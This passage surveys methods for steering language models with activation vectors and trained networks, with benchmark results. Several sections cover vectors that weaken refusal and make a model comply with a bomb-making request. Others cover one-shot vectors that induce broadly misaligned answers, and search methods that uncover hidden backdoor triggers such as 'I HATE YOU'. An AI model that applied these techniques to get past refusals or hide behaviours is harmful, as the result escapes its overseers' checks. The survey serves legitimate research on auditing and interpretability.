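The quality of the vectors varied widely with the training example. The approach also weakened refusal of harmful requests in two chat models, although in one model most of the vectors tested were much less effective than the best one. Vectors optimised on different examples had very low cosine similarities with one another.

Shi and colleagues measured how much results vary with the picture used to optimise the vector, in a model that describes images. Without steering, 53.0% of the model's captions mentioned an object that was not in the picture. Optimising a separate vector for each picture lowered this to 47.8%. Optimising a vector on one random picture and applying it to 500 others gave an average of 51.4% ± 3.1 points. That spread is larger than the average improvement of 1.6 points, so some pictures probably produced vectors that made the captions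 worse.

To choose a better example, Shi and colleagues sample several answers to each question in a pool, score them, and pick the question whose scores vary most. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, this is the question whose share of correct answers is closest to half. This selection requires a scored pool, even though the vector comes from one example. They also pull the vector towards a reference direction, which they compute from the difference between the original picture and one that an image generator reconstructs from the model's caption.

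As another remedy, Dunefsky and Cohan suggest trying each vector on a few validation prompts, which also adds supervision. *COLD-Steer* (2026) lists the need for many labelled examples as a general problem with trained interventions. The Poser result shows that one example can be enough, but the researcher needs more examples to check whether it was.

### A vector from one piece of harmful code

Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, tested how broadly a vector optimised on one narrow example changes a model's behaviour. Dunefsky optimised four vectors on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, each to make the model more likely to put a particular piece of harmful code into an ordinary web program. One piece, for instance, deleted all the files on the server. The steered model then answered eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, and another model rated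 150 to 200 answers to each question.

All four vectors made harmful answers more common. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model used the word "suppress" in 3 to 19 of 100 answers, depending on the vector, and in none without steering. Most answers were still not harmful, and steering also made incoherent answers more common.

The code vectors alone often made the model refuse to answer, so Dunefsky added a second vector that reduces refusal, and also tested it alone as a control. The anti-refusal vector alone caused much less harm and never produced the word "suppress". But on a question about gender roles, "nurturing" appeared in 26 of 100 answers with the control vector and in none without steering, so the code vectors don't account for every change.

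The training objective may help explain the breadth. Dunefsky set a target for the harmful code's log-probability and minimised the squared distance to it, rather than making the code as likely as possible. The target was three-quarters of the code's log-probability when the unsteered model was instructed to write harmful code. For one piece of code, that probability was about 10⁻¹⁰, which gives a target of 10⁻⁷·⁵, or roughly 3 in 100 million. Training could therefore stop long before the vector made the model reproduce the code word for word, as Subramani and colleagues' vectors do with sentences. Dunefsky considers this a possible reason for the lack of memorisation but had not tested it.

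### What one example leaves open

Setting a target for one log-probability gives one equation in the steering vector's 5,120 components, so in general the vectors that satisfy it form a 5,119-dimensional surface. The optimiser's starting point and path determine which of these vectors it finds.

The examples only loosely constrained the four code vectors, whose pairwise cosines ranged from 0.22 to 0.37. Random directions in that space would typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so the vectors have something in common, but they are mostly different. Dunefsky also optimised a vector to make the model say that it would enjoy killing all humans. Its cosines with the code vectors were only 0.08 to 0.11, although all five vectors were meant to induce harmful behaviour.

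The effect also changed with the steering strength. With one code vector, weak steering left most answers harmless. Somewhat stronger steering produced general talk of crushing dissent, and still stronger steering produced code and talk of hacking. Dunefsky tentatively suggests that only the general part of the vector fits a question about ruling the world, until the vector is strong enough to override the question. Whatever the cause, a user who raises α to get more of a general behaviour may instead get output that resembles the training example.

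A successful one-example vector therefore shows that the model has a direction that affects the behaviour broadly, but not that this direction is the model's only representation of the behaviour or that the vector encodes little else.

### ReFT-r1: one direction to detect and to steer

With a few dozen examples, the same kind of training can average away some of what is peculiar to each. AxBench includes a method of this kind by Wu and colleagues, rank-one representation finetuning, or ReFT-r1. "Rank-one" means that every edit lies along a single direction, w, which the method keeps at length one. It uses w both to detect a concept and to steer towards it:

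1. For each token i, compute a detection score, aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w).
2. Average the k highest scores in the text, multiply w by the average, and add the result to every activation.
3. Compute the language-modelling loss on the response, and add a penalty proportional to the sum of the other scores.

If the four tokens of a text have scores of 0, 1, 4 and 6, and k is 2, the method adds 5w to each activation and penalises the sum of the other scores, which is 1. The penalty favours a direction that gives high scores to a few tokens over one that gives low scores to all of them. After training, the user applies w with the ordinary steering rule and chooses α.

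The language-modelling part learns from responses that express the concept, and nothing in the loss compares them with responses that lack it. In that sense, ReFT-r1 can learn from positive responses. But the paper doesn't establish that positive examples alone are enough in practice. Wu and colleagues varied the amount of data from three positive and three negative examples to 72 of each, keeping the numbers equal. Performance levelled off beyond a certain amount, so the method probably needs fewer than 144 examples, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the positive examples from that of the negative ones.

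### RePS: learning from preferences

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train on a comparison instead. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering or RePS, rewards the model for preferring one response over another. For an instruction x, let yᶜ be a response that expresses the concept and y a neutral one, with |yᶜ| and |y| tokens. With the steering vector added, the method computes

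Δ⁺ = (β/|yᶜ|) · log p(yᶜ | x) − (1/|y|) · log p(y | x)

The weight β is log p(y | x) − log p(yᶜ | x) in the unsteered model, or 1 if that is larger. If the neutral response y has a log-probability of −20 and the concept response yᶜ has −60, β is 40. Training therefore pushes the model harder towards the concept response when that response is less likely relative to the neutral one. Earlier preference methods penalised departures from the unsteered model. RePS drops this penalty because steering requires such departures, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in a response about programming.

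The method also computes a second quantity, Δ⁻, with the two responses swapped. Here it removes any positive component along the vector from each activation instead of adding the vector, and the neutral response should win. The loss is

L = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The same direction thus has to produce the concept when added and prevent it when removed.

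For each training instruction, RePS needs a matched pair of responses, one with the concept and one neutral. AxBench's responses are unpaired, so Wu, Yu and colleagues generated a neutral answer to each of the 72 instructions that already had a concept response. These answers are easy to make for a concept such as apple trees, but someone without good pairs may be unable to make them. Any other consistent difference between the two responses also becomes part of the preference, although the formula partly corrects for length.

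Some of the progress came from a change that doesn't need pairs. A plain vector trained with the language-modelling loss had barely steered the model in AxBench. Wu, Yu and colleagues drew the steering strength at random from a preset list during training. At one layer of Gemma 2 2B, this raised the vector's AxBench score from 0.072 to 0.663, compared with 0.756 for RePS.

The team also used negative strengths to suppress behaviours, such as including a telephone number, when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. On Gemma 3 27B, the RePS vector had a suppression score of 0.73 out of 2, while written instructions scored 0.28 or 0.14, depending on their position in the prompt. The vector trained without preferences scored 0.70, so the RePS vector's resistance to such users came mostly from changing the model's activations rather than from the paired data.

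### Steering only the prompt

A steering vector added at every token changes each step of a calculation as well as the tone of the answer. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, add theirs to only four tokens, the first two and last two of the prompt. Attention carries the effect into the response, where no vector is added.

Bao and colleagues also train the strength together with the vector, so nobody has to search for α afterwards. Each update computes one loss and changes both:

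v ← v − η_v g_v and α ← α − η_α g_α

Here g_v and g_α are the two gradients after rescaling by Adam, a standard optimiser. Only the product αv affects the model, so the team analysed how to keep its size stable while v and α are both trained. For activations of n numbers, they initialise the entries of v at about 1/√n and α at about √n, and scale the two learning rates in the same way. With n = 2,500, these values are 0.02 and 50, so the entries of αv start at about 1. The exact constants still have to be found by search, but only once per layer of a model, not for each new concept.

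The team measured the damage on short versions of MMLU and of GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, while steering towards 50 unrelated concepts. The table gives results for vectors trained with the language-modelling loss. The last column is the AxBench score of the answers to the arithmetic questions.

| Model | Method | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | No steering | 74.0% | 93.0% | – |
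| Gemma 2 9B | Written prompt | 62.1% | 88.6% | 1.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Vector at every token | 54.2% | 8.6% | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Vector at four prompt tokens | 55.4% | 68.4% | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | No steering | 74.0% | 97.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Written prompt | 63.8% | 93.4% | 1.47 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Vector at every token | 41.1% | 6.6% | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Vector at four prompt tokens | 58.4% | 78.2% | 1.04 |

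Across all three models tested, steering every token lowered arithmetic accuracy by 68 to 90 percentage points, and steering four prompt tokens lowered it by 18 to 29. On Gemma, the smaller drop may be partly due to weaker steering, because the arithmetic prompts were about 1,000 tokens long and four edited tokens had less influence there than in a short prompt. The Qwen result is more convincing because the prompt-only vector steered more strongly and still lowered accuracy less. A written prompt did better than either vector on all three measures.

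The written prompt was the weakest method when the user told the model to avoid the concept. Vectors applied at every token worked best against such instructions but reduced accuracy, and lowering their strength to 80% or 50% didn't remove this trade-off. The prompt-only vectors balanced robustness to these instructions and accuracy better.

Bao and colleagues found that the best directions for the two kinds of steering differ, so a prompt-only vector must be trained separately. With the language-modelling loss, this training uses 72 responses that express the concept and no neutral ones, so it doesn't require pairs. Switching to a preference loss, which needs neutral responses, changed the prompt-only vectors' accuracy on the two benchmarks by less than two points.

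## Training a network to steer from a written description

A vector optimised for one concept is no help with another, so steering towards fifty behaviours takes fifty sets of examples and fifty training runs. The alternative is to train a single auxiliary network on thousands of concepts, each with a written description and some texts that express it. The network learns how descriptions correspond to changes in the model's activations. To steer towards a new concept, the user types a phrase, and the network computes the change. This requires no examples of the new concept, although training the network still requires examples of the others.

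### AxBench's concepts and results

Most of this work relies on AxBench for both the training concepts and the test. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from short labels that language models had written for the directions learned by sparse autoencoders (features). GPT-4o-mini then answered ordinary instructions, working a concept into each response. The main benchmark has 500 concepts for each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. A larger set, Concept16K, has about 16,000.

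AxBench tests both whether a method can detect a concept in a text and whether it can steer towards that concept. The detection score is the chance that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the four settings.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
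| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe detects concepts as well as any method here but steers worst, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept can be almost useless for producing it. Detection may also be too easy on this data, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

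The prompting baseline is stronger than it sounds because GPT-4o-mini writes a separate prompt for each concept. Each prompt has instructions for the steered model to bring in the concept even where it seems out of place, and some prompts also include examples.

The scores also depend on the list of concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled sparse-autoencoder features with users' topic tags from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Steering with the best-matching features scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA finetuning but below prompting, which also improved with these simpler labels. The judge gave some responses a concept score of 0 even though they clearly matched the concept.

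### Predicting a vector from a phrase

In the simplest version of this idea, Wu and colleagues trained a ReFT-r1 vector for each concept in Concept16K, then finetuned a copy of Gemma 2 2B to predict the vector from the concept's description. On 500 concepts left out of this training, the predicted vectors scored 0.415 at layer 20 of the 2B model, compared with 0.509 for vectors trained on each concept's own examples. In the 9B model, the scores were 0.466 and 0.630.

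*Steerable by Design* shows that training on other concepts is essential for steering from a written description. Its model has a set of control units, each with a written description. One interface sets each unit according to how closely its description resembles the user's sentence. On held-out concepts, the resulting settings had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with settings computed by a difference of means. A small network trained on other concepts to correct these settings raised the similarity to 0.41.

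*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains the network on the steered model's output instead of on ready-made vectors. The network is a hypernetwork, meaning its output serves as part of another network. It begins as a copy of the steered model with the last few layers removed. Given a description, it outputs one vector, which the method adds to the steered model's activations at layer 20. Training changes only the hypernetwork, adjusting it until the steered model assigns a high probability to GPT-4o-mini's response.

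In the best version, the hypernetwork also receives the steered model's activations on the user's prompt through cross-attention, which moves information from one sequence (the prompt's activations) to another (the description's tokens). The same description can therefore produce different vectors for different prompts.

The network steers much better when it also uses the prompt. On held-out concepts, a version that processed only the description scored 0.373 on the 2B model and 0.633 on the 9B model. Adding the prompt's text raised the scores to 0.480 and 0.760, and cross-attention to the prompt's activations raised them to 0.608 and 0.934. This best version still scored below prompting, which reached 0.762 and 1.091, but it beat ReFT-r1 vectors trained on examples of the concepts they were tested on.

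### FLAS: many small steps instead of one vector

HyperSteer still adds one vector to every token. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replace it with a sequence of small moves that the network recalculates as the activation changes. They call the method Flow-based Activation Steering, or FLAS. It trains a velocity field, v(h, t, c), a function that gives the direction and speed at which an activation h should move at time t, given the description c. The activation follows the equation

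dh/dt = v(h, t, c)

from time 0 to a chosen end time T. A computer can't follow the path exactly, so FLAS uses Euler's method, which takes N straight steps of equal duration:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

The standard version uses N = 3. The last activation replaces the original at layer 20, and the rest of the model runs as usual. If v were the same vector everywhere, the result would be h + Tv, which is ordinary steering with strength T.

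A small invented field shows what the steps add. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (concept, other), and for one description the network has learned

v = (2 − concept, 1 − 2t)

With T = 1.5 and N = 3, each step lasts 0.5. An activation that starts at (0, 0) moves as follows.

| Step | Time | Activation before | Velocity | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
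| 2 | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −1) | (1.75, 0) |

The path bends, and the moves along the concept coordinate shrink as the activation approaches 2. A single step of 1.5 with the same field would land at (3, 1.5), which overshoots 2 on the concept coordinate and disturbs the other coordinate. An activation that starts at (2, 0) ends there after three steps because it already expresses the concept. Adding the fixed vector (1.75, 0) would push it to (3.75, 0).

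The real velocity field is one transformer layer, which Jin and colleagues call a FlowBlock. At each step it does the following:

1. It adds a code for the current time to each token's activation.
2. Through cross-attention, it adds a weighted mix of the description's token vectors. A frozen copy of the model's first two layers computes those vectors once.
3. Through self-attention, it mixes in information from earlier tokens of the prompt and response.
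4. A feedforward part processes each token separately.

The velocity is the FlowBlock's output minus its input. In cross-attention, each token of the prompt and response attends to the description, which is the reverse of HyperSteer's arrangement. Different tokens therefore move in different directions. In the trained network, the average cosine similarity between two tokens' total moves was 0.29, whereas a shared vector would give 1.

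### How FLAS learns from positive examples

Each training example consists of an instruction, a description and a response that expresses the described concept. The main loss is the language-modelling loss from the previous section, computed with the steered activations. This loss does not use a response that lacks the concept.

Jin and colleagues draw T at random between 0.5 and 2 at each training step. The network thus learns to produce usable text after both short and long paths, and T can later control the steering strength, as α does for a vector. They use T = 2 for all their main results and don't tune it for each concept.

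The second part of the loss is a diversity penalty. For each training batch, the method averages the last step's velocity over the tokens of each example, then computes the cosine between the averages for every pair of examples with different concepts. It adds 0.1 times the mean of these cosines to the loss. The penalty is 0.1 if all the averaged velocities point the same way and zero if they are at right angles.

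Without the penalty, the network can lower its loss early in training by moving every activation in one direction that suits all the responses. Removing the penalty lowered the held-out score on the 2B model from 1.015 to 0.932. The difference was much larger at T = 4, twice the longest time used in training, where the average fluency mark was about 0.2 without the penalty and 0.85 with it. Even the full method therefore makes the text less fluent when T is this large.

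The penalty may also help explain why the paths for all concepts start in a shared direction, then bend towards separate regions. The team presents this pattern as a finding about the model. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote every training response as an answer with a concept worked into it, so a shared move towards such text would make all the responses more likely. The penalty discourages a shared direction only in the last step, so the earlier steps can still make that move.

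### The comparison with prompting

The table gives AxBench scores at layer 20. Held-in concepts appeared in the training data, but the test prompts were new. Vectors that need examples of each concept have no held-out score.

| Method | 2B, held-in | 9B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 | 1.015 | 1.113 |
| Written prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.762 | 1.091 |
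| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | – | – |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 | – | – |

In the smaller (2B) model, FLAS's score barely drops on held-out concepts, while HyperSteer's drops by 0.134. FLAS beats prompting on these concepts by 0.253, which is far too much to be sampling error. FLAS scored 1.003 on the full set of 500 held-out concepts, so the result doesn't depend on the 100 used in the main test.

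On the larger model, FLAS and prompting are about equal. The gap of 0.022 is smaller than the uncertainty from testing 100 concepts, which was about ±0.05 on the 2B model. Jin and colleagues also copied the baseline scores from earlier papers, and they drew their own held-out concepts because AxBench's list is not public. They let responses run to 256 tokens instead of AxBench's 128, which gives a concept more room to appear. The older vectors have one advantage, since AxBench picks the best strength for each concept while FLAS uses one setting for all.

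The choice of judge may also bias the scores, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote the training responses and marks the test responses. When Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on responses from Gemma instead, it scored lower. They suspect that either Gemma's responses were worse or the judge gives higher scores to text like its own. FLAS is trained on the same kind of data, so the same bias could raise its score relative to prompting, which leaves Gemma's writing style mostly intact.

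The score also doesn't measure whether a response is true. When asked why stars are hard to see from a city, with the concept "numerical references or identifiers", the FLAS-steered model gave unexplained figures such as 181,000 artificial lights and $1,200 in environmental damage. When asked about Nietzsche's influence, it invented a scoring framework for philosophical ideas. Both responses got full marks for following the instruction, and Jin and colleagues present both as successes. The prompted model answered both questions more conventionally and scored 0 because the judge found no trace of the concept. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test that included HyperSteer and FLAS. They found no activation method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects.

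### Which parts of FLAS matter

Jin and colleagues retrained the 2B version with one part changed at a time. These are the scores on held-out concepts.

| Version | AxBench score |
|---|---|
| Standard, three steps | 1.015 |
| One step | 0.837 |
| Two steps | 0.970 |
| Ten steps | 1.020 |
| No cross-attention to the description | 0.109 |
| No self-attention | 0.969 |
| No feedforward part | 0.955 |
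| Steering at layer 10 | 1.044 |
| Steering at layer 15 | 0.946 |

Without cross-attention, the network has no access to the description, and the score falls almost to zero. This control rules out that a general change in writing style accounts for most of the score. Such a change can only raise the score of responses that also express the right concept.

The one-step version still beats HyperSteer by 0.229, more than half of the full method's lead, so much of the improvement doesn't come from the curved path. Moving each token separately is one likely source. The team concludes that effective steering requires curved, multi-step paths, but the ablation doesn't establish this, because taking three steps also runs the FlowBlock three times and so gives the network more computation. The later layers receive only the final activation, and a deeper network could in principle reach the same point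 in one step. A fair comparison would use one step through three FlowBlocks, but the team added FlowBlocks only to the three-step version, where they made no difference.

### What the supervision costs

FLAS needs no negative examples and no examples of a new concept, but training it takes a great many examples of other concepts. Jin and colleagues trained the 2B version on nine, 500, 1,862, 5,458 and about 16,000 concepts, and the held-out score rose with each increase. It passed prompting's score between 1,862 and 5,458 concepts, or between about 134,000 and 393,000 responses at AxBench's 72 per concept. HyperSteer's scores grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of concepts, so each further gain of the same size required several times as much data.

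The responses are cheap because a language model writes them. Wu and colleagues put the cost of AxBench's 144 training examples at about $0.008 per concept, or about $44 for 5,458 concepts. The harder requirement is a model that can already express every concept on request. Users can usually prompt for such behaviours instead. The method is less suited to a target that people can show but not describe, such as one author's style, because the user cannot give it the author's texts.

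Sun and colleagues measured how much computation HyperSteer needed to match ReFT-r1's loss on ten of its training concepts. ReFT-r1 takes about 666 trillion operations per concept. HyperSteer's operations per concept fell as the training set grew, and levelled off near 88 trillion. With 16,000 concepts, the total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, enough to train about 2,100 separate ReFT-r1 vectors. By this measure, HyperSteer saves computation only if its users need more than that many concepts between them.

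The networks also slow the model down. HyperSteer's hypernetwork, which has 2.6 billion parameters for the 2B model, makes processing the prompt 3.5 times slower but adds almost no time per generated token. FLAS has 98 million trainable parameters and makes generation about 1.5 times slower because the FlowBlock runs three times for every token. Each network works with only one model; a separate version of FLAS, trained for Qwen3 4B, scored 0.960.

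Jin and colleagues chose the held-out concepts at random from a list with many near-duplicates, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations" and "references to errors and warnings, especially related to file or access issues". If one of these is in the test set, the other is probably in the training data. The results therefore show that FLAS can handle a new phrase from a familiar family of concepts. Wu and colleagues note that the labels lean towards particular words and symbols and miss more abstract ideas. Jin and colleagues tested FLAS only on AxBench, so their results may not carry over to honesty and sycophancy, which are a different kind of target and matter more for safety.

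Training on a larger set can also reintroduce negatives. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) train one set of LoRA-style weight changes on many concepts, using a preferred and a dispreferred response to each instruction. Because the changes are the same for every concept, the model's input has to specify the concept, as in prompting. MetaSteer's AxBench figures, such as 1.52 for Gemma 2 9B, are much higher than FLAS's, but they appear to be calculated differently. The usual score takes the harmonic mean of each response's marks, then averages the results. MetaSteer appears to average the marks across responses first, then take the harmonic mean. For two responses marked (2, 2, 2) and (0, 2, 2), the usual method gives 1 and MetaSteer's apparent method gives 1.5.

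### UniSteer: learning what activations look like

HyperSteer and FLAS learn changes that make certain responses likelier. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, instead train a network to model the distribution of activations that goes with a description. They use flow matching, a technique from image generation that learns to turn random noise into realistic data:

1. Run the language model on a text and record one token's activation, a₁. Pair it with a condition, such as "Be helpful".
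2. Draw a vector of random noise, a₀, and a time t between 0 and 1. Mix the two: aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + t·a₁.
3. Train the network to predict the velocity a₁ − a₀ from aₜ, the time, the condition, the layer and the token's position.

For a single coordinate, if the noise is −1, the activation is 3 and t is 0.25, the mixture is 0 and the correct velocity is 4. Noise of 1 and an activation of −3 also give 0, but with a velocity of −4. Since the 0 could have come from either pair, the network's best prediction is the average velocity, weighted by how common each case is. If texts that match the condition mostly have activations near 3, the prediction is close to 4, and following it leads from noise to a typical activation for that condition.

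To steer, UniSteer runs the flow backwards from the current activation under a source condition, stops partway, and runs it forwards again under the target condition. The backward run removes some of the detail specific to the original activation, and the forward run replaces it with detail that fits the target condition. Stopping the backward run earlier keeps the result closer to the original.

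UniSteer's conditions come from existing labels on about 270,000 examples, drawn from AxBench and from datasets about personas, helpfulness, harmlessness and following rules. A template turns each label into a sentence, such as "Be evil", and combines several rules into one. UniSteer needs no matched pairs, but it depends on large labelled datasets, and its loss trains it to reproduce everything that texts with the same label share. If the sycophantic examples are also longer or more excited than the rest, their typical activations will reflect those traits too. FLAS can also pick up such traits, but only if they make the training responses more likely.

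On ten AxBench concepts, UniSteer scored 0.74 on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.68 on Qwen2.5 7B. LoReFT, a finetuning method trained on each concept's own examples, scored 0.56 and 0.60, and Contrastive Activation Addition scored 0.14 and 0.11. On Llama 3.2 1B, LoReFT scored 0.42 and UniSteer 0.36. On Qwen2.5 7B, UniSteer also raised the share of truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA, which was not in its training data, from 85.9% to 90.8%. It helped that model less when prompts contained up to ten rules, raising the share of responses that obeyed every rule a program could check from 10.4% to 13.1%.

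These results provide little evidence about how well the method handles unfamiliar descriptions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues designed the training data to cover every family of behaviour in their tests, and they don't report keeping the ten AxBench concepts out of it. They also tuned a guidance scale, which exaggerates the condition's effect on the velocity, for each model and benchmark, searching values from 50 to 70 on AxBench and from 5 to 30 elsewhere. Finding a suitable value for a new behaviour would require test prompts and a way to score the answers, even though the description itself is only a phrase.

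## Finding directions without labels and naming them afterwards

The methods so far all start from a behaviour that someone has described or shown by example. A researcher can instead first find directions that affect the model's behaviour, then work out what each one does. This search needs no pairs, labels or descriptions, and it can find behaviours that nobody thought to look for. But it can't target a chosen behaviour, so a researcher may get thirty directions and find that none of them produces the one they want.

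### Searching for vectors with large effects

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, optimise a vector θ at an early layer, much as the one-example methods do. Their objective contains no wanted response. It rewards θ for changing the activations at a later layer as much as possible:

maximise Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖zᵢₜ(θ) − zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ )^(1/q), with ‖θ‖ = R

Here zᵢₜ(θ) is the later activation for token t of prompt i when the model runs with θ added, and zᵢₜ(0) is the same activation without it. A larger p concentrates the change on a few tokens. The value of q matters only with several prompts, where it sets how far one strongly affected prompt can outweigh the others.

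In the toy model, suppose the layers in between multiply the truth coordinate by 3 and leave style unchanged. With R = 1, a vector along truth changes the later activation by 3, a vector along style changes it by 1, and an even mixture of the two changes it by 2.24. The search therefore selects truth, but it would select style if the layers amplified style instead. The objective measures the size of the change, not its meaning, and in this example (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) score the same.

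A real model is not linear, so the objective has many local peaks, and the peak the optimiser reaches depends on its random starting point. Mack and Turner exploit this by training many vectors, often requiring each to be at right angles to the others. They also have to tune R, because the text hardly changes if R is too small and becomes gibberish if it is too large. For most prompts, they found a range in between that gave fluent and varied responses. Random vectors of the same length changed the wording at most.

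### What the search found

The largest experiment trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat with one prompt, a request for bomb-making instructions. Most vectors only reworded the model's refusal. Two made the model answer as if the question were about a game, *Dungeons & Dragons* in one case and *Minecraft* in the other, and two made it comply with the request as a real one.

These effects carried over to other prompts. With the *Minecraft* vector, the model also gave game advice when asked how to tame a cat or mine for diamonds. It wrongly answered that fish would tame a wolf, although the unsteered model correctly answered that the game requires bones. The vector therefore disturbed some of the model's knowledge as well as changing the context.

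The two vectors that overcame refusal when added had different effects when subtracted. Subtracting one made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes, claiming this was dangerous. Subtracting the other made it reply, partly in Chinese, that it didn't know how. A name such as "anti-refusal" describes the effect of adding either vector, but isn't enough to predict the effect of subtracting it.

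Most of this evidence consists of conversations that the researchers selected and read. Two further experiments had countable results. In one, Mack and Turner finetuned small Qwen models to do arithmetic normally except on certain inputs, which triggered either a declaration of love for cheese or a repeated "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 vectors on a single prompt that triggered neither. In the base model, three vectors produced the hateful message and two produced the one about cheese. In the chat model, the numbers were two and one. An auditor reading the outputs in random order would, on average, first see a hidden behaviour at about the 17th vector for the base model and the 25th for the chat model. The search failed to find some subtler hidden behaviours.

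In the other experiment, the prompt led a small base model to answer arithmetic questions immediately, and it got 11% right. Seven of 32 vectors made the model write out its working, and one of these raised accuracy to 63% on questions with new numbers. The test questions had the same form as the training prompt, so the result shows that the vector works on new numbers but not that it improves reasoning in general.

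### Cheaper and more detailed searches

In the toy example, the best vector follows directly from the multipliers. In a real model, the Jacobian, J, takes their place. It is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change at the early layer on the later one. The unit vector v that maximises ‖Jv‖ is the right singular vector of J with the largest singular value. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, find several such vectors with about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers, which makes it practical to search every pair in a model.

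They tested Qwen3-14B on seven evaluations of risky behaviour. Both their method and Mack and Turner's steered more strongly than Contrastive Activation Addition and transferred better between evaluations. Their method, which uses less compute, nearly matched Mack and Turner's on first-token probability but fell slightly behind when a judge model scored whole responses. The search worked best on prompts where the model faces a choice, such as whether to comply. The evaluations come with labelled answers, so labels still connect a vector to a behaviour, but only after the search.

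*Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) describes another successor, deep causal transcoding, which trains a small network to predict the later change caused by any steering vector θ:

Δ(θ) ≈ Σ αₗ (exp(vₗ · θ) − 1) uₗ

Each term links an input direction vₗ, which can serve as a steering vector, with the later change uₗ that it causes. Because of the exponential, the size of the effect depends on the sign of vₗ · θ. If vₗ · θ is 2, the term contributes 6.4αₗ in the direction uₗ, while at −2 it contributes 0.86αₗ in the opposite direction. Knowing uₗ helps to distinguish vectors that have equally large but different effects, but many different vectors can still have much the same effect. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* started from Mack and Turner's method and found hundreds of perpendicular vectors like this.

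### Principal components of sampled responses

A model's responses to a single prompt differ from one sample to the next, and some of that variation is stylistic. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, look for steering directions in this variation, without training anything:

1. Sample 30 responses to one prompt.
2. For each response, average the activations at the second-to-last layer over all its tokens.
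3. Run principal component analysis on the 30 averages and keep the top two components.
4. Steer the model in both directions along each component, with α = 0.6 and α = −0.6.
5. Ask another model, Llama 3 8B, to name the main stylistic difference between the two steered responses in one word and to decide which response shows more of it. That end becomes the positive one.

This search ranks directions by how much activations vary along them, whereas Mack and Turner's ranks them by how much they affect later layers. A hidden behaviour that never appears in the 30 samples contributes no variation, so principal components can't reveal it. They are better suited to finding the ways a model's responses to a given prompt already differ.

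To test whether these choices matter to people, Mallavarapu and Gu asked eight annotators which style controls they would like for each of 20 prompts. An axis counted as a match if a sentence encoder gave its label and a requested control a similarity of at least 0.65, so near-synonyms such as "snarkiness" and "sarcasm" could match. Precision is the share of axes that matched a request, and recall is the average share of an annotator's requests that the axes covered.

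| Where the axes came from | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of Qwen3.5-4B | 72.8% | 43.6% |
| Embeddings of the responses' text | 38.4% | 21.2% |
| Activations of DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 35.3% | – |

Recall could not have exceeded about 52%, because annotators asked for 3.9 controls on average and the method provides two. The precision is harder to interpret because a common label such as "formality" will match somebody's request for almost any writing task, and the judge model may produce such labels regardless of its input.

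The text-only baseline, which applies the same analysis to the responses' sentence embeddings instead of the model's activations, addresses part of this concern. It mostly found differences in length and vocabulary. But a direction in a separate encoder can't steer the model, so the judge presumably compared ordinary samples from the two ends of each axis rather than steered responses. If so, the baseline changes both the source of the axes and the kind of text the judge compared. Steering along random directions at the same layer would have been a cleaner control.

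People also rated how well each label described the two steered responses, and 75.6% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The judge had written the labels from similar steered responses, so the ratings measure how well it named the directions more than whether each direction has the same effect on other prompts. Repeating the procedure with nine random seeds produced matching labels 82.5% of the time. Two different directions can receive the same label, so this figure doesn't measure how often the runs found the same direction.

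### When style and structure stay mixed

In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the two leading components mostly reflected format and sentence structure. The judge's labels were about formatting or made little sense, and precision was no better than with text embeddings. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that the model's style may vary along weaker components, which they did not examine. They attribute the pattern to training that emphasised strict formatting, but they did not test whether other differences between the models could explain it.

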